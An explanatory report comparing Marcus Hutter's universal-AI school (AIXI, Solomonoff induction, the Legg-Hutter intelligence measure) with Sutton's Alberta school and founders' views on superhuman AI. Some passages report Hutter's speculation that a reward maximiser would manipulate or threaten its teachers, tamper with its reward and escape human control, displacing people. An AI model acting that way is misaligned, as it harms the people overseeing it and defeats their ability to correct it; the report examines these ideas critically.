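# From AIXI to alignment research: Marcus Hutter's circle compared with the Alberta school of reinforcement learning

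## Reinforcement learning, AIXI and the two schools

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which people train or design an agent to choose actions that bring it as much numerical reward as possible over time. The agent has to work out which ways of behaving bring the most reward from the many rewards it receives after acting, without a list of correct answers. Engineers have used the method to build programs that play Go and control robots, and AI companies use it in training their language models.

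This report compares two groups of reinforcement learning theorists. The universal AI school formed around Marcus Hutter, a German computer scientist who in 2000 proposed AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that maximises expected reward in any computable environment. Several people who worked on AIXI went on to alignment research, technical work to make advanced AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. The Alberta school formed around Richard Sutton at the University of Alberta in Canada. Sutton, who wrote a leading textbook of the field with Andrew Barto, argues that people should accept succession, the replacement of humanity by machines as the leading form of intelligence.

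### Agent, environment, reward

If a robot cleans a flat with a kitchen and a hall, the agent is the program that decides where the robot goes. The environment is everything else, including the floor, the dust, the people who come in with muddy shoes, and even the robot's own wheels and camera. In each cycle, the agent picks an action (kitchen or hall), and the environment returns an observation (a camera picture) and a reward (one point for every load of dust that a sensor in the robot's bin registers). A policy is a rule for choosing the next action based on all the actions, observations and rewards so far, such as "go back to whichever room had dust last time".

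Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe the agent's goal as getting as much reward as it can over the long run. This long-run goal makes the problem hard. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives the example of a chess player who receives a single reward at the end of a won game. An agent that maximized only the next reward would play terribly, because almost every move brings no reward.

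The two schools agree up to this point but differ on how the agent should represent its situation. Textbook reinforcement learning mostly works with states. A state sums up everything about the present that affects what comes next, so the agent can forget how it got there. Hutter dropped that assumption and used the complete history of actions, observations and rewards as the state. No state then occurs twice in the agent's life, so the agent cannot simply keep a table of what worked last time. It has to infer the rules of its world from its single history.

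### Building AIXI in three steps

Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, had worked out a way to do that kind of inference in the 1960s. Picture a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and feed it coin flips in place of a program. A particular program 3 bits long turns up with probability 1/8, one of 10 bits with probability 1/1024, and one of length ℓ with probability $2^{-\ell}$. The universal prior of a string $x$ is the chance that the machine, fed in this way, prints something that begins with $x$:

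$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ is the machine, $p$ runs over the programs whose output starts with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. A string with a pattern has short programs and therefore a high prior, while a random-looking string has no program much shorter than itself, so its prior is tiny. Hutter reads the formula as a compromise between Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the data and Ockham's preference for the simplest.

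The next step is Bayesian updating, the revision of probabilities in the light of evidence. With deterministic programs, this means discarding every program whose output disagrees with the data and keeping the relative weights of the rest. The method also works in a noisy world, because a mixture of deterministic programs can represent it. Hutter derives a bound on the predictor's total error. The error at each step is the gap between 1 and the probability the predictor gave to the symbol that came next. Over an infinite computable sequence, the squares of these errors add up to at most ½ ln 2 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the sequence. If that program has 100 bits, the total stays below 35, so the errors must shrink towards zero. For example, the digits of π look patternless, but a short program prints them, so the predictor soon gets them right.

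What remains is to act. If an agent knew the true probabilities of its environment, ordinary decision theory would already tell it what to do: average over the possible responses to each plan and follow the plan with the highest expected total reward. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the paper that introduced the model in 2000, Hutter put Solomonoff's prior in the place of the unknown true probabilities, after extending it to programs that read actions and print observations and rewards. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the result in one line:

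$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from right to left. Each $q$ is a program that could be the environment. $U$ runs it on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, and it prints the observations $o$ and rewards $r$. The last sum adds the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ of all programs that would print a given sequence of observations and rewards. The first part of that sequence has already happened, so the sum excludes programs that conflict with the agent's history, which is how the agent updates. The square bracket holds the total reward from the present cycle $k$ to the last cycle $m$, when the agent's life ends. Each remaining $\sum$ averages over what the environment might return in a cycle, and each $\max$ picks the best action given what the agent will know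 by then. The two alternate because the agent acts and observes in turn. Finally, $\arg\max$ returns the first action of the best plan, rather than the plan's value as $\max$ would. The weights do not add up to 1, but correcting them would multiply the value of every option by the same number, so it would not change the choice.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. In any single environment, some other agent may well do better. AIXI can't be run, because no computer can evaluate the sum over programs exactly. Hutter also defined a cut-down version that competes only with agents of at most $l$ bits and $t$ steps of computing time. Its own computing time is of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$, which is about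 $10^{30}$ times $t$ for agents of 100 bits.

### Two programs and a robot

Suppose the cleaning robot lives for two cycles and only two programs could be its environment. Under program A, which is 3 bits long, the kitchen yields one load of dust on every visit and the hall yields none. Program B has a slightly more complicated rule and is 5 bits long. Under it, the kitchen again yields one load but the hall yields four. Real programs would be far longer, but only the two-bit difference affects the result. The weights are 1/8 and 1/32, a ratio of four to one, so A starts with probability 0.8 and B with 0.2.

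A robot that looked only one cycle ahead would go to the kitchen, where it is certain to find one load, because the hall offers an average of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. AIXI counts the loads from both cycles. If the robot starts in the kitchen, it finds one load but doesn't learn which program is right, because both predict the same result there. Its best second move is to stay, for a total of 2 loads. If it starts in the hall, it finds nothing with probability 0.8 and then goes to the kitchen for one load. With probability 0.2, it finds four loads and goes back for four more. The average total is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 loads, so AIXI sends the robot to the hall first, even though the hall is probably clean.

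| | Probability of A | Probability of B | Expected total, kitchen next | Expected total, hall next | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, two cycles left | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | Hall |
| Hall gave 0, one cycle left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Kitchen |
| Hall gave 4, one cycle left | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Hall |

Looking at the hall once shows which program is true and, in the more likely case, reverses the agent's choice of action. AIXI needs no added bonus for curiosity. As Genewein and colleagues point out, it explores when it expects the information to increase its reward, and stops once it is certain enough.

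The result is also sensitive to program length. If program B were one bit longer, the starting probabilities would be 8/9 and 1/9, and going to the hall first would be worth 16/9, or about 1.78, which is less than 2. The robot would then spend its whole life in the kitchen and never find out about the hall. Program length in turn depends on the choice of universal machine. Switching machines adds at most a constant to program lengths, which theorists often treat as harmless in the limit, though Genewein and colleagues grant that it may have practical effects. A pure predictor keeps receiving data that eventually outweigh the constant, but an agent that chooses where to look may never collect the data that would correct its beliefs.

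### Where the reward arrives and where the agent stands

Two features of this construction matter a great deal for safety. The first is that the agent receives reward as part of what it perceives. In his 2003 paper, Hutter splits a single input into a regular part and a reward. He includes the reward because people will eventually be the environment that the agent deals with, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". But the formula contains only the reward number, which for the robot comes from the sensor in its bin. Dust appears nowhere in what AIXI maximises. As long as the sensor goes off when the robot picks up dust and at no other time, the difference between maximising reward and collecting dust is invisible.

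In a talk at the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's late-2025 programme *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, argued that theories such as AIXI define an agent's beliefs and goals in terms of actions and percepts, whereas a theory of alignment needs goals about the world itself. For example, the owner of a cleaning robot wants the floor itself to be clean.

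The other feature is that the agent stands outside its environment. Hutter originally modelled the two as Turing machines that share one tape for actions and another for percepts, while each keeps a private work tape that the other cannot reach. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" and compares it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but cannot be rewritten by anything in the game. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, contrasts such a player with an agent that is part of the world it acts on. This second agent is smaller than its world and cannot hold a full model of it, and the world can change the parts it is made of. Any real robot is in this position, since its owner can open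 the casing and replace the program. AIXI's formula does not account for such an event.

Every hypothesis AIXI considers is computable, or a computer can at least approximate it from below, but neither is true of AIXI itself. Its hypotheses therefore exclude any world that contains a second AIXI, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that guarantees do not hold there if they assume the true environment is among the hypotheses. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to fix this by giving agent and environment access to the same special oracle, which puts both on one level of computability. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the result, although that agent still has unlimited computing power. They examined the most direct change, in which the agent predicts its own actions along with its percepts, and proved that for some sequences of actions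 such an agent fails to learn even a trivial environment that returns each action as the reward. They do not know whether the agent would ever produce those sequences by itself.

### Lugano, Canberra and Edmonton

In 2000, Hutter joined Jürgen Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA, an artificial-intelligence institute near Lugano in Switzerland. The first AIXI paper still has a Munich address, but the 2003 account came from IDSIA, where much of the early theory was developed. Hutter later became a professor at the Australian National University in Canberra, the school's second and larger base. According to his *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*, he moved to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, in 2019. At the University of Alberta in Edmonton, the researchers around Sutton study agents with limited computation that learn from experience.

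Both schools start from the same agent, one that acts to collect reward, yet several members of Hutter's circle turned to alignment while the best-known member of the Alberta school came to defend succession. The work may have shaped their views, since someone who spends years on a perfect reward-maximiser may notice what such an agent would do. Or people who already worried about powerful machines may have picked the theory that seemed to describe those machines. The contrast may also be weaker than a few famous names suggest. Schmidhuber belongs to the history of universal AI and does not fit the pattern, and some of Hutter's students never worked on safety.

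The answer depends on who counts as an alignment researcher. Here the term means someone who has published technical work with the stated aim of making advanced AI pursue what people intend, or who has held a post devoted to that aim. Typical problems, both listed by Demski and Garrabrant, are value learning, in which a system has to learn the goals of people who are inconsistent and less capable than it is, and corrigibility, which means getting a system to let people modify it. Expressing worry in an interview is not enough, and neither is a theorem about AIXI unless its author applies it to alignment. Hutter lectured on AIXI at the Sydney programme on AI safety, but his abstract deals with optimality and approximations and does not mention safety, so that lecture alone would not qualify him. His 2024 keynote at the Australian AI Safety Forum, "ASI Safety via AIXI", is a better reason to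 count him.

Here, a succession advocate is someone who holds that people should accept or welcome replacement by machines. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an online essay, also applies the word to ideologies that present replacement as inevitable. A forecast alone does not make someone an advocate here, because a person can expect an outcome and work hard to prevent it. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a magazine article, describes the most extreme advocates, who think that AIs could become our moral superiors and that even aligning them with human values would be wrong. An advocate need not go that far, and most researchers in both schools may not be advocates of either kind.

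## What the founders of universal AI expected of superhuman machines, 1985 to 2012

Ray Solomonoff, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter, who founded universal AI, all expected machines to overtake humans in intelligence, but none of them wrote about it mainly as a warning. Solomonoff, who devised the universal prior, published a forecast in 1985. Schmidhuber has given his views in papers and interviews, and Hutter wrote an essay on the subject in 2012.

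Ray Solomonoff thought about the dangers of AI early. Grace Solomonoff (2026), in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, writes that in his third year at the University of Chicago he called for a conference of scientists on the possibilities and dangers of cybernetics, then the usual name for the study of thinking machines. Nobody responded. A Lifeboat Foundation profile says he was concerned with both the benefits and the dangers of AI throughout his career.

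### Solomonoff's arithmetic of acceleration

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) divided the field's development into seven milestones, A to G. A was the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which he attended. B would be a general theory of problem solving, C a machine that could usefully work on improving itself, and D a machine that could read almost any English text. E would be a machine with roughly human ability in fields such as mathematics and science. F would be a machine as capable as the whole community of computer scientists, and G one many times more capable than that community. He saw B as the bottleneck, anywhere from 1 to 50 years away, and complained that commercial success was drawing bright graduate students away from theory.

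Solomonoff expected progress to speed up after milestone E. Training the first such machine would be expensive, but copying its memory into the next one would be cheap, so he expected ten thousand copies within about ten years. He estimated that only several thousand people were responsible for advances in computer science, so the copies would roughly double the research community. The cost of computing had been halving about every four years, and he reasoned that with twice as many researchers it would halve in two.

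Cheaper computers do more research, which makes computers cheaper again. Hutter calls this pattern "Solomonoff's law" and quotes a version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in 1996. In it, computing speed doubles with every two years of research. Once machines do the research, the first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the next three months. The infinite series of doublings takes four years in total.

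| Doubling | Speed of the machines doing the research | Time needed if every doubling takes equal work | Time needed if each doubling takes twice the work of the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 years | 2 years |
| Second | 2 | 1 year | 2 years |
| Third | 4 | 6 months | 2 years |
| Fourth | 8 | 3 months | 2 years |
| All later ones | 16 and above | 3 months in total | 2 years each |

The argument depends on every doubling taking the same amount of work. If each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before, as in the last column, the faster machines only just keep up with the added work, and speed keeps doubling every two years.

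Solomonoff's own model consists of two equations. Let $c$ be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and let $x$ be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. If people spend money on artificial researchers at a rate $R$, then

$$\frac{dc}{dt}=Rx,\qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt}=Ac$$

According to the first equation, the community grows faster when computing is cheap. According to the second, computing gets cheaper faster when the community is large. The constant $A$ is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, which makes $x$ double every four years as long as $c$ stays at 1. Combining the equations gives

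$$\frac{dc}{dt}=R+\frac{A}{2}\,(c^2-1)$$

Once $c$ is large, it grows at a rate proportional to its square, so each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's series. In this model, the community becomes infinite at a finite date. Solomonoff put that date 4.6 years after the start for $R=1$, which means spending enough each year, at the starting price, to equal the human community. With a tenth of that spending, the explosion comes after 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it comes after 21.5, a delay of only about 17 years.

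Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally. In science, he wrote, infinities usually mean that the equations stop being valid nearby. He also admitted that his faith in technologies nobody had discovered yet was based only on past performance. But he thought growth by a factor of at least 100 was very likely. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would reduce this to $100 million. If people then spent $10 million a year, the infinity point would follow about 11 years later, around 2036.

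Hutter cites economic history to support such jumps. The economist Robin Hanson estimates that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson suggested that superhuman machines might cut the doubling time to a month or even a week. He was extrapolating from only two earlier jumps, and Hutter, following Schmidhuber, warns that plots of accelerating progress can depend on which data their makers select.

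### Future shock and the machine as adviser

Solomonoff reasoned that a scientific community a hundred times as large would get through a century of science in a year. He asked his readers to imagine relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, fusion bombs, lasers and computers all arriving within twelve months, though any one of them might take a person years to understand. He called this "future shock" and had little confidence that people would handle it well. People had already had decades to think about nuclear energy, yet in his view the weapons had brought no security and the power stations had cost far more than expected.

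Solomonoff's remedy was to use the machines themselves to work on the problem. They could explain each new technology to people, and if nobody could understand the explanation, people would be foolish to use the technology. They could also predict the results of social policies, though this is difficult because publishing a prediction can change what people do. Many people might get hurt under one forecast and nobody under another, and either forecast could come true if published. Solomonoff proposed giving the machine "ethical guidelines" for choosing between such forecasts, or having a person decide which to publish. He also worried that people would feed the machine selected data to get the answer they wanted.

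Throughout Solomonoff's paper, machines advise the people who make the decisions. No machine in it works against its makers, and the guidelines for forecasts are the closest he comes to alignment research. He granted that people might not use even excellent predictions wisely, but he ended optimistically, describing a future "far more exciting than the wildest eras of the past".

### Schmidhuber and the values of the survivors

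Schmidhuber developed a theory of self-improvement alongside Hutter's theory of action. His Gödel machine, from 2003, is a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for improvements, as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The user can choose any utility function to define what counts as useful, and this function scores outcomes much as reward does for AIXI.

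In 2011 Schmidhuber answered questions about AI risk from Alexander Kruel, who wrote online as XiXiDu and ran a series of such interviews from 2011 to 2013 (Gyrodiot, 2020, *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*). The introduction to XiXiDu's *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (2011) describes him as wanting to build an optimal scientist and then retire. When Kruel asked how probable it was that badly made AI would wipe out humanity, Schmidhuber replied, "Low for the next few months," and gave no estimate for any later date. Kruel also asked whether an AI at or below human level could improve itself to massive superhuman intelligence within hours or days. Schmidhuber called the probability high for the next few decades, mostly because some of his own group's work seemed "almost there". In *Philosophers & futurists, catch up* (2012), he again argued that progress towards self-improving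 AI had gone well beyond what many philosophers and futurists knew.

Kruel also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before building it. Schmidhuber replied, quoting one of his own papers, that all attempts to ensure there will be only provably friendly AIs "seem doomed". He predicted that once somebody posted a practical recipe for a self-improving AI, many users would give their copies many different goals, some in conflict with human goals. The AIs would compete for physical resources, and those whose goals best helped them to multiply would become dominant. The survivors would define in hindsight which values are good, because only survivors promote their values.

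Readers found two weak points. One, jimrandomh, accepted the argument and was shocked that Schmidhuber hadn't drawn the obvious conclusion that whoever finds the recipe shouldn't publish it. Another, loup-vaillant, thought the answers contradicted each other. If an AI can become vastly superhuman within days, the first one to do so could take over before it had any rivals, and its goals would prevail without competition. A third reader replied that the world is large and that an AI without physical means might run into many practical problems. Schmidhuber's picture of many competing AIs requires some such obstacle to slow the first one down.

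Schmidhuber's remark about survivors may be a prediction that the winners will approve of their own values. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone else should approve of them. The remark could also mean that winning is all there is to being good, in which case a world without people would be no worse than any other outcome of the competition. Only this second meaning supports succession, and it is unclear from his answer which he meant.

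In later statements to newspapers, he played down the danger. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he predicted machines smarter than humans within two decades and gave the reassurance in the title. But interest is weak protection, since biologists dissect animals that interest them. In 2023, after prominent researchers had warned that AI might cause human extinction, he disagreed in an interview with the German newspaper F.A.Z., *Verglichen mit der Wasserstoffbombe ist KI mehr als harmlos* ("Compared with the hydrogen bomb, AI is more than harmless"). He said that hydrogen bombs could wipe out civilisation within two hours without any AI, and that some of the researchers using age-old arguments to warn about AI were probably just looking for attention. But he was comparing the bombs with today's AI, so the comparison doesn't apply to the self-improving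 machines he had predicted to Kruel.

In an undated statement on organism.earth's page *All quotes from Jürgen Schmidhuber*, he expects AIs to eventually spread from the biosphere through the solar system, the galaxy and the rest of the visible universe, where "humans won't be able to follow". He compares the change to the origin of life 3.5 billion years ago and says it will transcend humankind as we know it.

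He predicts that machines will become the leading form of intelligence, and he compares the change to the origin of life, which implies that he considers it momentous. But an advocate of succession has to hold that people should accept or welcome the change, and he does not say that in any of these statements. On this evidence, he forecasts succession rather than advocating it, and he regards resistance as futile. The label "succession advocate" fits him better in the wider sense used in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, because he presents replacement as inevitable.

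### Hutter on speed and intelligence

Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) replied to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had analysed the singularity at length in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010. Schmidhuber's 2012 paper and one by Hanson answered the same article. In *Hutter on Singularity*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson called Hutter's reply the best apart from Hanson's own and "relatively savvy on social issues". Hutter agreed with Chalmers on nearly everything but thought Chalmers had avoided saying what intelligence is, and therefore what it would mean for intelligence to explode.

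Hutter imagines a society of software minds in a virtual world, perhaps initially scans of human brains. He calls these minds insiders and the biological humans who watch them outsiders. A speed explosion is a rapid increase in the insiders' computing power, while an intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in intelligence to far beyond the human level. Hutter argues that a speed explosion could happen without any insider or outsider experiencing an intelligence explosion.

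If extra computing power speeds up the insiders and their surroundings by the same factor, nobody becomes more intelligent. The insiders notice no difference unless they can observe the physical world, which seems to slow down. If computing power grows fast enough, they experience an endless future within a finite stretch of outside time, and the physical world appears to them to come to a halt. The outsiders see the insiders speed up until they can no longer follow what the insiders are doing.

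If only the insiders speed up, they can think longer about each thing they observe, which should improve their decisions, but they get less new information for every hour of thought. If only their surroundings speed up, they know more when they decide but have less time to reason. Hutter suspects that both gains have limits. The extra power could also support more insiders, each no cleverer than before. He sees no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent it is, although a beehive does seem more intelligent than a bee.

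### What happens to the people outside

The danger to outsiders depends on where the computing power comes from. In an inward explosion, the insiders turn a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, until they reach "computronium", the best computer that physics allows. The outsiders survive, and for a while they can record the insiders and study them in slow motion, but they fall further behind until they can't understand what they see. In the end they may see only noise, because perfectly compressed information looks random. Attaching computers to human brains doesn't help for long, since the artificial part keeps growing and makes the biological part superfluous.

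In an outward explosion, the insiders turn more and more matter into computers. They compete for resources with people, who are less intelligent and can probably only flee. Later the expansion becomes too fast to escape, "ending or converting the outsiders' existence". Hutter describes this as a threat but devotes only one paragraph to it.

Hutter thinks computing is currently growing both inward and outward, and that outside constraints will determine the balance. But inward growth has to stop at computronium, after which computing power can increase only by using more matter. Hutter also argues that competition will favour insiders who want resources. He doesn't draw the conclusion, but if both points are right, the harmless inward explosion is likely to turn into the dangerous outward one unless something holds the insiders back.

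### The upper bound on intelligence

Hutter takes his definition of intelligence from earlier work with his student Shane Legg. They defined it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and measured it on a scale from 0 to 1, on which AIXI has the highest possible score. Intelligence would then have an upper bound, which seems at first to rule out an intelligence explosion.

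In a world that consists only of noughts and crosses, a perfect strategy exists and nobody can be more intelligent than a player who uses it, however fast computers get. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but running it takes too much computation, so players can only get closer to it. A change of scale can make progress towards perfect play look like an explosion. If $I$ is a player's intelligence and perfect play scores 1, then $1/(1-I)$ turns 0.9 into 10, 0.99 into 100 and 0.999 into 1,000, and goes to infinity as $I$ approaches 1. Hutter thinks that the original scale is more plausible and that the infinity comes from the choice of units.

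An upper bound on intelligence protects people less than it seems to. Hutter notes that among agents close to AIXI, a tiny lead might decide who survives, just as a split second decides a race. The protection also depends on how far below the bound people are. Hutter considers whether humans are already near-optimal at achieving their goals, in which case machines would be faster but still comprehensible. "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out either," he writes. He sees no good reason why the increase in intelligence from worms to dogs to people should end with us.

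### A society of AIXIs and the price of a life

The people who build the first insiders can choose the insiders' goals. "But ultimately we will lose control," Hutter writes, because AIs will build further AIs. Those that want resources will get more of them and spread, until most minds in the society compete for resources and limit their hostility only when doing so benefits them. This is essentially Schmidhuber's argument about utility functions, and in both versions the designers' choice of goals matters less over time. Hutter mentions but does not pursue an alternative, in which a world government or collective mind suppresses competition. This could reduce privacy and individual freedom.

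Under this pressure, he argues, the insiders become more and more intelligent, and since AIXI is the most intelligent agent, their society should approach a society of AIXIs. We could then use the theory of AIXI to predict how such minds would behave. Hutter informally guesses that an AIXI would probably listen to a teacher, and would make copies of itself if it expected them to serve its goals. It would probably also manipulate or threaten its teachers to get more reward. He asks whether it would tamper with the reward system, which Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had just begun to study formally. He leaves open whether pure reward maximisers would be friendly or psychopathic.

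The theory is less suited to this job than he suggests. AIXI's guarantees don't extend to a world that contains a second AIXI, let alone a society of them. The insiders would be limited copies that only aim to be AIXIs, and a theorem about the ideal agent need not hold for them.

Hutter thinks that we value life largely because it is costly to produce and replace. Software minds would be cheap to copy, so he expects this motive to weaken long before any explosion. He expects governments to stop paying his salary once a digital version of him delivers the same research for almost nothing. Someone with a backup from yesterday might try a deadly sport, since they would lose at most a day. If AIs are abundant or have backups, he writes, it may be ethically acceptable to freeze, modify or even kill them at will, and laws against such experiments may never appear.

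The prediction that people will stop caring about copied minds is believable, because people already treat software that way. The ethical claim that they would be right to stop needs more support. Hutter also says that any sufficiently high intelligence is conscious, whatever it is made of, so the copies he describes as disposable would be conscious beings. Their low price explains why people might stop caring about them but doesn't justify it. The existence of a thousand other minds doesn't make a death less of a loss, though a recent backup of the mind that died would.

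### What will happen, and whether it is good

Near the end of the essay, Hutter says he has considered only which futures are plausible and "not whether these or other futures are desirable". He is unsure how much influence people have and asks whether anyone can beat evolutionary forces, having said earlier that a singularity might already be unavoidable. He also regards desirability as subjective and wonders who "we" are when we ask what we want. He mentions some possible universal values: diversity, friendly AI and the long-term survival of at least one conscious species that appreciates the universe around it. Given his view of consciousness, machines could satisfy this last value without any humans, but he only raises it as a question and says the discussion is beyond the article's scope.

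| | What will happen | What becomes of people | Is it good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | Machines do a century's research in about a year | They keep making the decisions, with machines as advisers | Exciting, if people use the machines wisely |
| Schmidhuber | Self-improving AIs compete and spread through the universe | They cannot follow | The survivors will define "good" |
| Hutter | A speed explosion, and perhaps a society of near-AIXIs | They become spectators, or the insiders displace them | He leaves it open |

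Solomonoff, Schmidhuber and Hutter agree most about the speed of change and least about who will be in charge. In Solomonoff's account, people decide what to do with the machines' advice, so he can ask whether they will decide well. Schmidhuber and Hutter expect competition among machines to settle which goals prevail, which would leave human wishes with little influence. Someone could expect this and still think the outcome terrible, but in these texts neither man said that it would be terrible or that people should welcome it.

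Hutter's essay is also evidence on whether the theory alone leads people to alignment research. By 2012 he had worked on AIXI for more than a decade. He had written that an outward explosion could end human existence and that a reward maximiser would probably threaten its teachers, and he treated both as interesting predictions about the future. He gave his keynote on making superintelligence safe with AIXI twelve years later, after several of his students had gone into alignment research.

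## Shane Legg, from a theory of intelligence to DeepMind

Shane Legg worked out the definition of intelligence with Hutter while he was Hutter's doctoral student. In 2009, three years before Hutter's essay, Legg spoke publicly about the dangers of advanced AI. In 2010 he co-founded DeepMind, a company that set out to build advanced AI.

### From Auckland to Lugano

Legg, a New Zealander, wrote his master's thesis at the University of Auckland in the mid-1990s on Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction that Hutter later built into AIXI. He then spent two and a half years as a database programmer. He told Despres in *Interview with Shane Legg* that the job taught him regular office work was "totally and absolutely not for me".

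Before his doctorate, Legg also worked at Webmind, an AI start-up founded by Ben Goertzel. In the early 2000s the two men popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a machine that can do practically any cognitive task a person can. According to ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder*, Legg suggested the word "general" to an author who needed a title for a book about AI with broad abilities.

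In 2001 Legg read *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which Ray Kurzweil predicted superhuman AI. According to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved*, he came to believe the book's claims that computing power and the amount of data would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. He reasoned that people would have a strong incentive to find algorithms that could use both. His forecasts for AGI grew out of this argument, which doesn't depend on any theorem about AIXI.

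By 2004 Legg was publishing with Hutter. He defended his thesis in Lugano on 17 June 2008, with Hutter as adviser and Schmidhuber as co-adviser, according to USI's notice of the event, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008).

### The Legg-Hutter measure

An IQ score compares a person with other people, so it can't compare a person with a fly or a chess program. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted an absolute scale for all of them. They borrowed an idea from research on animals. Nobody can explain a task to a rat, so experimenters give it food when it does the right thing. Legg and Hutter likewise use reward to show an agent how well it is doing. Their measure adds up the reward an agent can expect in every computable environment, with more weight for simpler ones:

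$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is an environment. $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$, and this length determines the environment's weight, as in the universal prior. The weighted sum, $\Upsilon$, is the agent's universal intelligence.

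Legg and Hutter defend the preference for simplicity with an example from intelligence tests. Someone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although a complicated polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58. They want agents to gain, on average, from making the simpler guess. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. However, nobody can give infinitely many environments equal weight, so a critic who drops the preference for simplicity has to propose other unequal weights.

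IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A program that merely records which action earned the most reward after each observation would score higher. The measure also doesn't count luck as intelligence. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who offers a player twenty ten-dollar notes, one at a time, and will shoot anyone who accepts the thirteenth. A sensible player who doesn't know this soon starts accepting every note. A less intelligent player might refuse the thirteenth and survive, but accepting it was still the more intelligent choice.

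AIXI gets the top score by construction, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from a ranking of agents that Hutter had designed to match AIXI's equations. No computer can calculate the score exactly. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness tried to turn the measure into a practical test. Veness was then at the University of Alberta, so work on universal AI was also going on at the Alberta school's own university.

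### A robot that sweeps and a robot that spills

The formula doesn't depend on what the rewards are for. Suppose a cleaning robot can either sweep up dust or spill it in each of ten cycles. In an environment called Tidy, it receives a reward of 0.1 whenever it sweeps, and in another called Filthy, whenever it spills. If the shortest program for each environment is 5 bits long, each has a weight of 1/32. This example leaves out all other environments. One robot always sweeps, and another always spills. A third sweeps in the first cycle, then keeps sweeping if it received a reward and spills from then on if it didn't.

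| Robot | Total reward in Tidy | Total reward in Filthy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sweeps | 1 | 0 | 1/32, or about 0.031 |
| Always spills | 0 | 1 | 1/32, or about 0.031 |
| Learns from the reward | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9/32, or about 0.059 |

The robot that always cleans and the robot that always makes a mess are equally intelligent by this measure. The learner scores almost twice as high because it finds out which behavior is rewarded and then does it. If the program for Filthy were one bit longer, the robot that makes a mess would score only 1/64, because of the program's length and not because dirt is bad. Every number in the table would stay the same if the choice were between curing patients and poisoning them, as long as the programs kept the same lengths.

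Legg and Hutter deliberately put the goal in the environment so that they could set any agent any task by changing the rewards, as a trainer can teach a dog many tricks with the same treats. Changing what earns the reward can therefore also give a capable agent bad aims. Someone who thinks that intelligence includes good judgement about what to aim for has to explain how a machine could be both brilliant and vicious. Legg and Hutter don't have this problem, because their definition of intelligence leaves that judgement out.

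The definition doesn't make such a machine likely. It can't show which goals engineers will choose or which ones a machine will pick up in training. But anyone who expects intelligent machines to be kind needs a reason beyond their intelligence.

### Can anyone prove that an AI is friendly?

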